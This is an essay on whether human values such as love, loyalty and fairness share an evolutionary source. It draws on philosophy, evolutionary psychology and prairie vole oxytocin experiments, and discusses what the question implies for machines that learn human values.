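# Whether human values share an evolutionary source, and what that means for teaching them to machines

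## What it would mean for love, loyalty and fairness to share a source

Human values are lasting concerns that guide people's choices across situations, such as family, friendship, honesty, freedom or a football club. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether these values have one source or many, and biologists and psychologists have since joined the debate. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the question later. Some of them want to build machines that learn what people value, but such a machine will have evidence of only a small part of it.

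Suppose Anna discovers that her oldest friend, Tom, wound back the mileage on a used car before selling it to a stranger. The buyer has become suspicious and asks Anna what she knows. She cares how Tom's life goes and does not want him prosecuted, which is love in the broad sense. He has stood by her for years, and she feels that one does not hand a friend over, which is loyalty. It also bothers her that the buyer paid for something he did not get, which is fairness. Love and loyalty mostly favor protecting Tom here, but they can conflict. Anna might think that being made to own up would be best for Tom and still feel that informing on him would be a betrayal.

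People in Anna's position mostly expect to shield the friend. In *Punish or Protect*, Weidman, Sowden and colleagues (2019) ran 10 studies with 2,847 participants, who consistently expected to protect people close to them who had done something wrong, particularly a severe theft or sexual harassment. People who shield a friend can still mind what he did. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) describes five experiments, with 2,170 participants, on wrongs done to a third person. When the wrongdoer was someone close, participants wanted the authorities to punish that person less, but they punished the person more themselves and were more likely to confront them directly.

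People can see partiality as morally good, not only as a temptation that morality has to overcome. In three of the four studies in *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017), participants rated a person who acted impartially as less morally good than one who favoured somebody close. Children also sometimes favour their own group. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children*, they reported mild wrongs at equally high rates whichever group the culprit belonged to, but were much less willing to report a severe wrong when the culprit was from their own group.

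Anna's behaviour could come from three separate concerns or from one. If she has three, she weighs them against each other, and a more serious offence adds weight on both sides, because the stranger has lost more and Tom has more to lose. If she has one, it might be a concern for keeping a valuable relationship in good order. She would then be shielding Tom from the police because she doesn't want to lose him, and confronting him because a man who cheats strangers may one day cheat her.

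### Motives and their evolutionary history

A drive is an inborn source of motivation, such as hunger, fear or the urge to care for an infant. An intrinsic value is something a person values for itself. A derived value is something a person values because she expects it to bring about something else she values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated against flu because she values not having flu. If she stopped believing that the vaccine worked, she would lose the derived value but keep the intrinsic one. A person can value the same thing in both ways. Anna, for example, may value Tom's company both for itself and for the lifts he gives her.

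Inclusive fitness measures an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives who carry copies of them. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised the inclusive fitness of those who had it. A by-product is a trait that came along with an adaptation but did not help it spread. For example, haemoglobin is an adaptation for carrying oxygen, and the red colour it gives blood is a by-product. Tenderness towards infants is a good candidate for an adaptation, and the tenderness many people feel towards puppies may be a by-product of it.

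Why a trait evolved is a separate question from how it works in the living creature. Biologists may call an adult bear altruistic when it helps its young, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word in this use does not imply that the bear acts "for the sake" of them. A mother's love is not a disguised interest in genes, which she may never have heard of, just because it spread by helping to spread hers. Thinking that it is would be the opposite mistake to reading a motive into the bear's altruism, and is at least as common. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) points out that organisms cannot observe how their actions affect their lifetime fitness, so they cannot pursue it directly. They need other things to want, which is how selection for fitness alone can produce many different wants.

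### Four senses of a common source

*Common function* means that two values evolved because they solved the same kind of problem. For example, a parent's love for a child and a sister's affection for her brother both lead people to help relatives. The more broadly we describe the problem, the less it means to say that values share a function. *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours* links care to a mother's nurture of her offspring, fairness to reciprocal altruism (one individual makes a sacrifice for an unrelated one, and both gain over time) and loyalty to conflicts between groups over territory. These are three different problems, but they count as one if we describe them all as "cooperation". If we describe the problem as "spreading genes", every adaptation in every animal, including sweat glands, has the same function, and the claim becomes trivial.

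*Common ancestry* means that two values depend on mechanisms inherited from one older system. Romantic attachment and parental love would be an example if the bond between mates reuses brain systems that first tied mammalian mothers to their young.

*Common mechanism* means that one process or computation in the living person produces both values. Suppose Anna feels guilty when she short-changes a stranger and when she lets down a friend, and that this guilt is a single process that responds to any harm she has caused. A drug that dulled guilt would then weaken both her fairness and her loyalty. De Font-Reaulx reads many neuroscientific studies as supporting the view that the mind computes expected value in one basic currency. That would be a weaker kind of sharing, because two values can be compared in the same currency and still be distinct.

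*Common learning* means that a person acquired two values during life from the same inborn rewards. A girl whose parents hug her for sharing her sweets and for sticking up for her brother may come to care about fairness and loyalty through one reward, affection. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group situations in which we have been rewarded, and that we come to value those situations for their own sake. If he is right, a value can be both learned and intrinsic. Whether it counts as derived depends on what supports it now, not on how the person acquired it.

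None of these kinds of shared source implies any of the others. Traits can share a function but have separate mechanisms. Fever and disgust at rotten meat both protect the body from infection, but one is a rise in temperature and the other is a feeling. Loyalty and fairness might likewise both have evolved to keep cooperation going, while loyalty depends on attachment to particular people and fairness on comparing who got what. Traits can also share an ancestor but not a function, as with a bat's wing and a human hand, which descend from one ancestral forelimb and are used for quite different things. A shared mechanism does not require shared learning, since one process of fear can operate at a cliff edge without any teaching and in a dentist's chair after one bad visit. Shared learning can also produce separate mechanisms. For example, parental approval could train a child into an automatic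 habit of silence about family matters and also teach her an explicit rule about equal shares. Finally, a single mechanism need not have a single ancestor, since evolution can assemble one process from parts of several older systems.

So Anna's three pulls may all be adaptations for living with others and still be three motives.

### The dispute over self-love

Long before anyone could ask about adaptations, philosophers asked whether people value anything for its own sake other than their own good. Psychological egoism is the view that they do not. Later writers most often attribute it to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Hobbes explained pity as grief that comes from imagining the same calamity happening to oneself. He explained charity by saying that nothing gives a man better proof of his own power than finding that he can satisfy other people's desires as well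 as his own. He explained parents' affection for their children in the same way.

Bernard Mandeville, whose *Fable of the Bees* appeared in 1714, took the analysis further, and *Parental Affection and Self-Interest* (Sheridan, 2007) collects his examples. Mandeville claimed that someone who snatches an infant from the fire has only spared himself the pain of watching it fall. He considered a mother's love a passion, and held that all passions "center in Self-Love". He offered two signs of this. Her love grows as the child becomes more responsive and so more interesting to her, and a stronger passion can push it aside. He imagined a father living outside society who feeds and cherishes his son, knocks him down when the boy provokes him, and is affectionate again once the anger has passed. The observation is sharp, but the argument falls short. Anger can also drive out hunger, which shows that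 passions compete but not that they are all forms of self-love.

In 1726 Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, gave the reply that persuaded most later philosophers. His *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* separated self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular passions for particular things. Butler argued that happiness consists in getting the things one has particular passions for. Eating food gives more pleasure than swallowing a stone only because the eater already has an appetite for food. A creature with only self-love would therefore have nothing to be happy about. Butler also answered the objection that every desire is somebody's own and in that sense selfish. He replied that people may talk that way if they like, but they will then need new words to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his advantage from one who rushes into certain ruin for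 a friend, or for revenge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who gains from playing hockey. An egoist can admit that the player must want to play hockey and still hold that satisfying this desire is part of the player's own welfare. Butler's argument does establish that self-love cannot be people's only desire, but it leaves open whether they want another person's good for its own sake. An egoist could accept hunger and vanity as basic desires and derive friendship from those.

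David Hume took up that gap in two appendices to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* of 1751. In one of them, *Of Self-love*, he mocked the "philosophical chymistry" that turns friendship into self-love. He asked what self-interest could move a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief when its death frees her from the work. He argued that hungry and thirsty people want food and drink directly, and the pleasure comes afterwards. The desires for fame, power and vengeance work the same way, since a man without vanity takes no delight in praise. Hume saw no reason to treat benevolence differently.

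Hume's other argument, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, is that a chain of reasons has to stop at something desirable on its own account. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health; if you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful; if you ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason. This shows that there is at least one ultimate end, but not that there are several. Hume's two chains stop at pain and at pleasure, as a hedonist would expect. His case for several ends depends on the catalogue of passions in *Of Self-love*.

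Hume distrusted hidden causes in psychology. He thought that the less obvious explanation often turns out to be right in physics, but that a passion is unlikely to arise from reasoning too subtle for the person who feels it to detect. He did not consider natural selection, a hidden cause that acts over generations and need not be anyone's motive. A biologist can therefore trace the mother's grief and the friend's loyalty to inclusive fitness and still agree with Hume that neither is a form of self-interest.

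### Why the number matters to a machine

Value learning means having a machine infer what people value from their choices, their judgements or their words. An assistant might observe what Anna buys, whom she helps and what she complains about, build a model of her values, and act on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, a widely studied method, infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour by assuming that the agent acts more or less effectively to get what it wants. The inference can be wrong even in simple cases, since a man who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf may believe it is tuna.

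A reward function assigns each situation a number for how good it is to the agent. A program that learns chess by trial and error might receive 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Capturing the opponent's queen then brings no reward, but the resulting position is very valuable because it tends to lead to a win. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies such agents, the "value" of a state is the reward the agent can expect from then on. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, but the contrast between reward and value is close to the one between intrinsic and derived value.

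Most of what people care about never shows in their behaviour. For example, de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to act on that value. He calls the task of predicting such values from the ones a person has shown the "value generalization problem". The task looks hard because people value things as different as fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech, the preservation of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He observes that prediction would be fairly easy if people valued things exactly in proportion to the pleasure and pain they bring.

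Anna weighs the harm that exposure would do to Tom (L) and the breach of loyalty (Y) against the unfairness to the buyer (F). If a, b and c are the weights she gives them, she keeps quiet when a × L + b × Y is greater than c × F. A machine that has observed her returning excess change to shopkeepers for ten years has some evidence about c. If her three concerns all derive from one, such as a wish to be known as a reliable partner, the same evidence also helps the machine estimate a and b, and it can work out which course serves that wish better. If the concerns are separate, her record with shopkeepers provides almost no evidence about b, and the machine needs to observe her in a situation that tests her loyalty.

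Only some kinds of common source would help the machine. If two values share a mechanism, they are connected in Anna today, so evidence about one is evidence about the other. Values that merely shared a function in the distant past may have no such connection now, and a machine that relied on that shared function could be confidently wrong. De Font-Reaulx is more hopeful than the list of burgers and tigers suggests, because many values are derived from others and a machine can calculate them. The dislike of scorpions, for example, follows from caring about health and bodily integrity. But that calculation has to start from the intrinsic values, and if love, loyalty and fairness are among them, the machine must learn the weight of each one from evidence about that value.

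## How selection for one thing produces many separate wants

A gene variant spreads when the creatures that carry it leave more copies of it than the carriers of rival variants leave of theirs. Natural selection favors a thicker coat, a keener nose or more affection for cubs in foxes only if the trait leads to more copies of the genes behind it in later generations. Yet even clever animals want many different things, not just to spread their genes, and the reasons for this explain how values as different as love and fairness could come from the same cause.

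### Why no ancestor could aim at fitness

Imagine a woman, fifty thousand years ago, who has caught a fish and could eat all of it or give half to her sister. If she wanted only to spread her genes, she would have to compare the two options by working out

(change in her own surviving children) + ½ × (change in her sister's surviving children).

Her sister's gain counts for half because any gene variant she carries has roughly an even chance of being in her sister too. Selection favors sharing if it adds more than twice as much to her sister's total as it takes from her own. But to work out either number, she would need to know how half a fish today affects illness, hunger and births over the next twenty years. She couldn't learn this by trial and error, because most of the results would come after her death.

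The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that nobody had the concept of fitness before the twentieth century. Biologists have only recently worked out many of the causes of reproductive success, so even an ancestor who had the concept and tried to maximize her fitness would have done badly.

Tooby and Cosmides (2015) argue in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* that neither engineers nor evolution could, even in principle, build a device that works out in every situation what will maximize a quantity such as lifetime fitness. Yudkowsky thinks such a device is possible in principle. A creature could be born knowing that eating fatty food usually leads to offspring, eat it for that reason, and stop if it learned otherwise. He argues that no such creature evolved because selection modifies existing animals in small steps and cannot redesign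 a whole brain at once. Animals had rewards for eating and mating for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. When planning did evolve, the simplest change was to use it to get those existing rewards. Yudkowsky's argument is safer because it doesn't depend on a claim about every possible machine.

### Cheaper guides

Selection could produce responses to things an animal can detect. Tooby and Cosmides point out that running helps an animal survive if it runs away from a lion, but not if it runs towards one. Selection therefore acts on the link between information and behaviour, and it spreads circuitry that makes the animal flee when it sees a stalking lion.

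Rewards work in a similar way. Eating sugary food in autumn helps an animal store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. The animal doesn't need to know any of this. It only has to like the taste of apples and work out how to get more. Taste works as an immediate guide because it went along with reproductive success over many generations. Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers", meaning that an animal does what its evolved circuits make it do, whether or not that still spreads its genes.

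A single guide to behavior would not have been enough, because whatever makes a brain good at choosing nutritious food is of little use for finding a fertile mate or noticing who takes more than he gives. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to installing one program for writing and another for playing music, and they conclude that the brain consists of many programs, most or all of them specialized. Since a word processor and a music player can run on the same chip, the comparison better supports the idea that different problems need different criteria than the idea that they need separate machinery.

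Yudkowsky's account involves less specialization. In his view, animals evolved many rewards, including ones for eating, building nests, helping siblings and forming alliances, but a single ability to learn and plan could serve them all. Two values would then use the same ability and differ in what activates it. Shard theory, a later account of how people acquire values, develops this idea.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also describes how the guides form layers. He takes the idea of a "vicarious selector" from the psychologist Donald T. Campbell. This is an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before the action can kill the animal. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry, and so stands in for the poison that would otherwise have killed the animal. Heylighen traces such selectors back to the membrane of the first cells, which let food in and kept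 toxins out. Later selectors are generally more abstract and anticipate events further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, for example, while a person who sees a thorn bush can imagine the pain and walk round the bush. The upper layers in humans include beliefs, feelings and social norms.

Heylighen holds that these selectors never add up to one utility function, a single score for every possible situation. Each handles a different part of the problem over a different stretch of time, and when they conflict, people resolve the conflict consciously, through something like a discussion. This seems to conflict with the view, which de Font-Reaulx draws from neuroscience, that the mind computes expected value on one basic scale. A hungry man in front of a thorny bush full of berries has to either reach in or not, so something has to settle the conflict between his hunger and his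 fear of pain. That could happen without a common score, though, if strong enough pain interrupts eating. Heylighen argues from general principles of control in living systems and reports no brain measurements, so his paper cannot show which arrangement people have.

He also describes living things as having a value system "aimed at maximizing their fitness", the kind of language Tooby and Cosmides reject. His own example of an animal eating a poisonous fruit because it tastes sweet shows why they reject it. Selection removes such mistakes only when they are systematic.

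### Sweetness and sexual desire: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people always choose the sweetest food they can get, and eating a food regularly affects their expected number of surviving children as follows.

| Food | Sweetness | Effect in the old environment | Effect today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unripe figs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Ripe figs | 6 | +0.2 | 0 |
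| Sugared drink | 9 | (did not exist) | −0.1 |

In the old environment, choosing the sweetest food also means choosing the best one for fitness. Once refined sugar is available, following the same rule means choosing the sugar, which is the only item on the list that does harm.

Suppose that one act of sex in fifty leads to a pregnancy, and that over the same period a couple with moderate desire have sex 50 times and a couple with strong desire 100 times. Ignoring the pause that each pregnancy brings, the first couple can expect one pregnancy and the second two. With contraception that cuts the chance to one in 5,000, they can expect 0.01 and 0.02. Stronger desire still leads to more pregnancies, but it now makes almost no difference to fitness.

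The two guides can also fail separately. In a country with cheap sugar and no contraceptives, sexual desire would still track fitness, but the taste for sweetness would not. Before either change, an observer could have explained everything these people did by supposing they wanted to spread their genes. Afterwards that explanation no longer fits, because people who wanted that would give up both sugary drinks and contraceptives.

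Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) describes taste buds that led our ancestors to sugar and fat when both were scarce, and that now lead people to ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral diet. He traces a path from eating chocolate to weight gain, fewer dates and fewer children, but gives no figures for the later steps. His argument depends only on people continuing to like sweet things when they have no use for the calories. In a later comment, he added that ice cream also lacks the old connection with micronutrients, and may not contain sugar if the maker has used a substitute.

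An evolutionary mismatch occurs when an adaptation operates in an environment unlike the one that shaped it. According to Tooby and Cosmides, a mental program of any complexity takes hundreds of generations to evolve, so even farming is too recent to have produced new ones. Simpler changes can happen faster. Some herding peoples evolved to digest milk as adults, which only required keeping an infant ability switched on. But humans have not evolved to digest cellulose, although our ancestors lived for millions of years among forests full of it and sometimes starved.

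Tooby and Cosmides think the mismatch is especially large in social life. Our ancestors lived in bands of perhaps 50 to 150 people, many of them close relatives. In a band that size, Anna would probably have known the man who bought Tom's car.

### One cause, several contents

Natural selection explains both why people like sugar and why they want sex, but these are different wants. We can learn almost nothing about how much a man wants sex from how much he likes sugar. The two also don't share a function in any useful sense, since liking sugar helped people feed themselves and wanting sex helped them reproduce.

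It is debatable whether selection ever favoured one thing. When soot blackened the trees of industrial England, dark peppered moths became more common, and when the air cleared, the light ones recovered. One could say that selection favours a changing list of traits, and that fitness is only our name for how strongly it favours them. The blogger dynomight argues in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that only reproduction counts, so genes that make someone good at getting attractive people to laugh will not spread if that person never has children. Both descriptions seem to fit the moths, since dark colouring spread, and it spread because birds ate fewer dark moths, leaving more to breed.

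Yudkowsky writes that the single goal splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". The number is figurative, and the image can mislead, because human wants do not fit together to make fitness the way the shards of a pot fit together to make the pot. A man could satisfy many of his wants with chocolate, Bach and a reliable contraceptive, and have no children.

The contents of our values need not be arbitrary. An inborn guide to behavior could spread only if following it went along with survival and reproduction for a very long time, which rules out most things a creature might conceivably want. We should not expect a species with an inborn love of breathing smoke, for example. Some wants may be by-products of adaptations, as the pleasure of listening to Bach perhaps is, but they still depend on those adaptations.

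The separate guides to behavior that selection produces can still be related in content. New guides often build on old ones. Imagining thorns, for example, would deter only someone who had felt pain. Two guides can also track overlapping benefits. The same friend may share his food and help defend one's children, so it would not be surprising if affection and trust often went together. Selection could have produced close connections between love, loyalty and fairness, or hardly any, so we need evidence about those particular values to find out which we have.

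A machine could therefore infer little about what people want just from the fact that they evolved by natural selection. If it assumed they were pursuing fitness, it would wrongly predict that men compete to donate sperm.

### Do people pursue fitness at all?

Tooby and Cosmides argue against the idea that people strive for fitness by pointing out that sperm banks have to pay their donors, while many men pay for sex that they hope will not lead to a child. They add that in a range of wealthy countries, the people who can afford more children choose to have fewer.

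Some AI researchers treat human evolution as a warning about training a system for one goal and getting another. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (2022) tried to separate the claim that humans don't maximize fitness from the more controversial claim about AI. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with mechanical reasoning that would serve their genes better. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. Soares expects most people to refuse, and to find that their reasons have nothing to do with how many descendants they would leave. The example relies on introspection, so what people do with real opportunities is better evidence.

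In a reply to Soares, Martin Randall counted the low interest in donating to sperm banks as evidence against fitness-seeking, but not as conclusive evidence. He reported that sperm banks accept only 1 to 10% of applicants and that their rules make it harder to find a partner. Ben Pace argued that women could in theory have far more children than before by having their eggs removed and paying others to carry the pregnancies, and that people would have eagerly done this if they were maximizing fitness. Shoshannah Tekofsky answered that a woman who tried it would face condemnation, and that her children might suffer for it too.

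Tekofsky criticized Soares's claim most directly. She knew people who made all their major decisions around the number and quality of their offspring, and she called humans "mediocre" maximizers whose environment had changed too fast. She pointed out that contraception now gives an advantage to people who want children for their own sake. Another commenter, tailcalled, agreed that selection might eventually produce people who aim at fitness directly, but replied that this concedes the point about people now. Rob Bensinger asked whether parents who wanted fitness would be tempted to have many poor children instead of a few rich ones, if that left more descendants. Most parents would presumably recoil from the idea, but a fitness maximizer would have no reason to.

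Part of the disagreement was over what "optimizer" means. Tekofsky counted people as optimizers even if fear stopped them from taking the action they knew to be best. She developed her case in a separate post, *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, but no longer stood by it, as the title indicates. In the post she admits she is confused about what a maximizer is. A comment on it distinguishes why parents' love evolved from what the parents themselves care about.

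Other critics wanted to change what counts as fitness. A commenter called averros argued that human behaviour makes much more sense if fitness includes the spread of ideas as well as genes. By that measure, a celibate priest who teaches hundreds of children might do very well. But almost anything a person does can spread some idea, so the broader measure could fit whatever people want. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, made the narrower point that the history of selection fits both "spread your genes" and "spread your patterns, whatever they are made of", so it is unclear which goal people are supposed to have missed.

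Another defence is based on results. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's own standard, and *have we really forsaken natural selection* likewise finds people surprisingly well aligned with it. The human population is certainly large, but that doesn't show that people care about their genes, since they can multiply without caring, as rabbits do. TekhneMakre, another commenter on Soares's post, also noted that selection concerns how common a gene is relative to its rivals, which population size does not show.

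Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws* places humans somewhere between pursuing fitness half-heartedly and carrying out adaptations blindly. It describes Ondine's curse, a rare disease in which the brain's control of breathing fails. A patient who no longer feels any urge to breathe may reason that he still needs oxygen and breathe deliberately. So reasoning can sometimes replace a missing drive, though not while the patient is asleep. But the patient is reasoning about staying alive, and need not think about his genes.

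The same is true of most people who plan for a family. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who replied to Soares, argued that our ancestors could not have evolved to value inclusive fitness because they had no concept of it for their rewards to attach to. James Payor objected that they did have ideas such as a multitude of descendants or the power of a family, and that he valued some of these himself. Pope agreed that people had such ideas and thought it no coincidence that they value them more than fitness. The two disagree less than they seem to on this point, because a wish for grandchildren is another guide that usually tracked fitness.

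In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish wanting children from wanting to pass on genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, leaving her personality unchanged and making her immune to every illness. They expect that many parents would be thrilled, and that nearly everyone would accept the treatment once it proved safe and cheap. Nobody can test that prediction yet, and some parents might mind more than they expect. But a parent who said yes would, out of love for his child, be giving up every copy of his genes that she carried.

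## Love and its descent from parental care

A father who would accept a gene-replacing treatment for his daughter out of love probably feels that love because, over many generations, it helped the genes of fathers like him to spread. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours traits of this kind. According to Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help a relative spreads if

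rb > c.

The cost, c, is the number of surviving offspring the helper loses by helping, and the benefit, b, is the number the relative gains. Relatedness, r, is the factor of one half for the woman with the fish and her sister. It depends on the recent ancestors two people share. It is 1/2 between parent and child or full siblings, 1/4 between half-siblings, and 1/8 between first cousins.

Suppose a man helps his sister through several hungry years. She raises three children she would otherwise have lost, and he has one child fewer. Then r = 1/2, b = 3 and c = 1. Since rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, selection favours the help. If she were his half-sister, rb would be only 0.75 and selection would work against it. For selection to favour helping a first cousin at the same cost, she would have to raise more than eight extra children.

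A man is as closely related to his brother as to his son, but most men do more for the son. This is consistent with Hamilton's rule, since a meal that saves a baby's life may make little difference to a grown man. Animals also rely on simple cues to direct parental care. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb in the hours after birth, and she will accept an unrelated lamb that has the same smell. Shepherds have long used this to get a ewe to adopt an orphan, by dressing it in the skin of her own dead lamb.

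Shared genes don't easily explain why mates help each other. A husband and wife usually have no recent ancestor in common, so their relatedness, r, is about 0, and so is rb, however large the benefit, b, of her help to him. But she can benefit through their children. If she nurses him through a fever and one more of their children survives as a result, that child is hers too. So love between mates and love for children may have a common function, raising the young, at least in species where both parents help. Friends share neither genes nor children, and returned favours may explain more of what they do for each other. A common function doesn't show whether selection also built one kind of love out of another, which is a question about ancestry.

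### From infants to mates

All mammal mothers feed their young on milk, so some kind of maternal care must be about as old as the mammals. Only about 4% of mammal species form lasting bonds between mates, according to *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025). These bonds evolved in animals whose brains could already make them want to stay close to an infant. The easiest way for such bonds to evolve may have been for another adult to trigger the same response.

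The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt proposed in *Love and Hate* (1970) that love descends from parental care, basing the idea mostly on observed behaviour. He traced kissing to mothers who fed their infants mouth to mouth, and noted that lovers often talk to each other as if to babies. The philosopher Patricia Churchland proposed a neural version of the idea in *Braintrust* (2011). In her account, brain systems that first supported only an animal's care for its own body came to support care for infants as well, and later for mates, kin and friends. She thinks that morality grew out of this broader care.

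Biologists call the reuse of an old trait for a new purpose co-option. *Proximate and Ultimate Perspectives on Romantic Love* presents the co-option of mother-infant bonding as a complement to the anthropologist Helen Fisher's older theory, in which romantic love belongs to a set of independent emotion systems. Fisher distinguished sexual desire, attraction to one person and long-term attachment. The two ideas are compatible if parental care gave rise only to the attachment.

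The most detailed proposal for how the brain forms these bonds comes from the neuroscientists Michael Numan and Larry Young, who compared the mother-infant bond with the pair bond in 2016. During birth, cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, release pulses of the hormone oxytocin. Oxytocin also acts inside the brain, including in the nucleus accumbens, which helps animals learn what is worth pursuing. Numan and Young proposed that oxytocin acts there with dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, to strengthen connections between neurons. In their account, signals from one infant, arriving through the amygdala, then go on activating a circuit for attraction that runs from the accumbens to the ventral pallidum, so the mother keeps wanting to be near that infant. In animals that form pair bonds, mating would trigger the same change, with the partner's smell in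 place of the infant's.

Vasopressin, a close chemical relative of oxytocin, seems to matter more in males. It affects cells by binding to proteins called receptors. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, reports that blocking one of these receptors, V1a, before mating can stop males from preferring their partner and from attacking strangers. Reducing the number of V1a receptors in the ventral pallidum caused a similar loss of preference.

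Brain scans of people only partly fit the proposal. According to *Romantic love evolved by co-opting mother-infant bonding* (2023), romantic and maternal love activate overlapping areas, including parts of the striatum, the middle insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Many of these areas have a high density of oxytocin and vasopressin receptors. But two meta-analyses also found activity distinctive of each kind of love, and some of the circuits that Numan and Young described do not appear to be involved in human romantic love. The overlap in the striatum is weak evidence that one kind of love evolved from the other, because the striatum also responds to food and money.

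Fish and birds also pose a difficulty for the idea that love between mates grew out of nursing. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which drugs that block oxytocin-type receptors made monogamous cichlid fish and zebra finches less affectionate towards potential mates. Neither animal gives milk, so this family of hormones can support bonds between mates without any history of nursing. But both care for their young, so the experiments are consistent with the broader claim that love between mates grew out of parental care of some kind.

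### Voles with and without the receptor

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the prairie vole, a small North American rodent. Mated pairs share a nest, raise their pups together and usually drive off strangers. The closely related montane vole does not form pair bonds. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports that prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in the brain's reward circuits, including the nucleus accumbens, while in montane voles the receptors are concentrated in areas that control sexual behaviour.

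Researchers usually measure the bond with a partner preference test. They house a male and a female vole together for hours or days, then tether one of them at one end of an apparatus and an unfamiliar vole of the same sex at the other. The untethered vole moves freely, typically for three hours, while they record how long it huddles with each.

In the classic experiments, female voles given oxytocin in a fluid-filled cavity of the brain came to prefer a particular male, and blocking the oxytocin receptor with a drug prevented this. Keebaugh and Young then used a virus to add oxytocin receptors to the accumbens of young females. As adults, these females were more affectionate with their partners and took better care of unfamiliar pups. This is some of the best evidence that bonds with partners and with young share a mechanism, because a single change in one brain region affected both. Dopamine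 also plays a part in partner preference. Gossman, Lowe and colleagues (2024), in *Corticotropin-releasing factor and GABA in the ventral tegmental area modulate partner preference*, describe an earlier experiment on the region that supplies much of the forebrain's dopamine. Inhibiting either of two types of neuron there during a brief courtship led male voles to prefer that partner.

By about 2020, popular accounts at least told a simple story in which oxytocin was the chemical of love and bonds could not form without it. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this by removing the receptor altogether. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to create three lines of voles, each with a different mutation that disabled the receptor gene. A radioactive marker that normally binds to the receptor did not bind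 in the mutants' brains.

Each vole lived with a normal vole of the opposite sex for seven days before the three-hour test. Across the three lines, the experiment compared 106 mutants with 106 normal voles. Mutants of both sexes in all three lines spent more time huddling with their partner than with the stranger, much as normal voles did. Every group except the males of one line also attacked the stranger more than the partner. Those males showed no significant difference, but there were only eight of them.

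The mutants were attentive parents as well. In two of the lines, Berendzen and colleagues found that mutant mothers and fathers spent as much time in contact with their newborn pups as normal parents did. The mothers had trouble with milk, and fewer of their pups survived to weaning. Those that did weighed less. Even so, the mothers did far better than mice without the receptor, which cannot release milk and lose every pup within a day of birth.

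Blocking the oxytocin receptor with a drug prevented a bond even though removing the receptor did not. Berendzen and colleagues suggest that the drugs may also have affected other receptors. Oxytocin can also act through the vasopressin receptor V1a, which the mutants still had. The mutants had lacked the oxytocin receptor since conception, so other pathways may have taken over while their brains were developing, although the researchers found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin that would support this.

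Later experiments suggested that the receptor affects how quickly voles bond. Normal females prefer their partner after six hours together, and normal males after about five days. Sharma and colleagues found that voles without the receptor showed no partner preference at those times, but females developed one after a day and males after seven days. Females without the receptor were also friendlier to unfamiliar males after bonding, so preferring a partner and rejecting others seem to be partly separate behaviours. Groups in these tests had as few as eight voles, and the journal's reviewers called the evidence solid but wanted larger samples.

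Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, got a different result in females. They implanted optical fibres to record activity in the accumbens while the voles interacted. Their ten mutant females clearly preferred their partner after six hours and tended to avoid the stranger, whereas Sharma and colleagues had seen mutants huddle with strangers more than normal females did. The two studies came from the same laboratory and used the same mutation. The fibres or the small groups might explain the difference, but nobody has shown this.

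In Long and colleagues' study, all ten normal males preferred their partner after five days. Of the nine mutants, five preferred the partner and three strongly preferred the stranger. In their first half-hour with the partner, the mutants that later chose strangers had spent more time pressed up against her, while those that later chose the partner had spent more time sniffing. That comparison depends on three males of each kind, and Long and colleagues urge caution about it. They conclude that oxytocin speeds up bonding but is not strictly necessary for it, which would explain why briefly blocking the receptor can appear to prevent the bond altogether.

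### Friendship in voles

Prairie voles also form lasting ties with particular animals of their own sex, as do meadow voles, which live in groups for part of the year and are not monogamous. Beery, Lopez and colleagues found that females of both species worked harder to reach a familiar vole than an unfamiliar one, whatever its sex (*Social selectivity and social motivation in voles*, 2021). Anyone who derives friendship from the bond between mates therefore has to explain how meadow voles can have something like friendship without bonding with mates.

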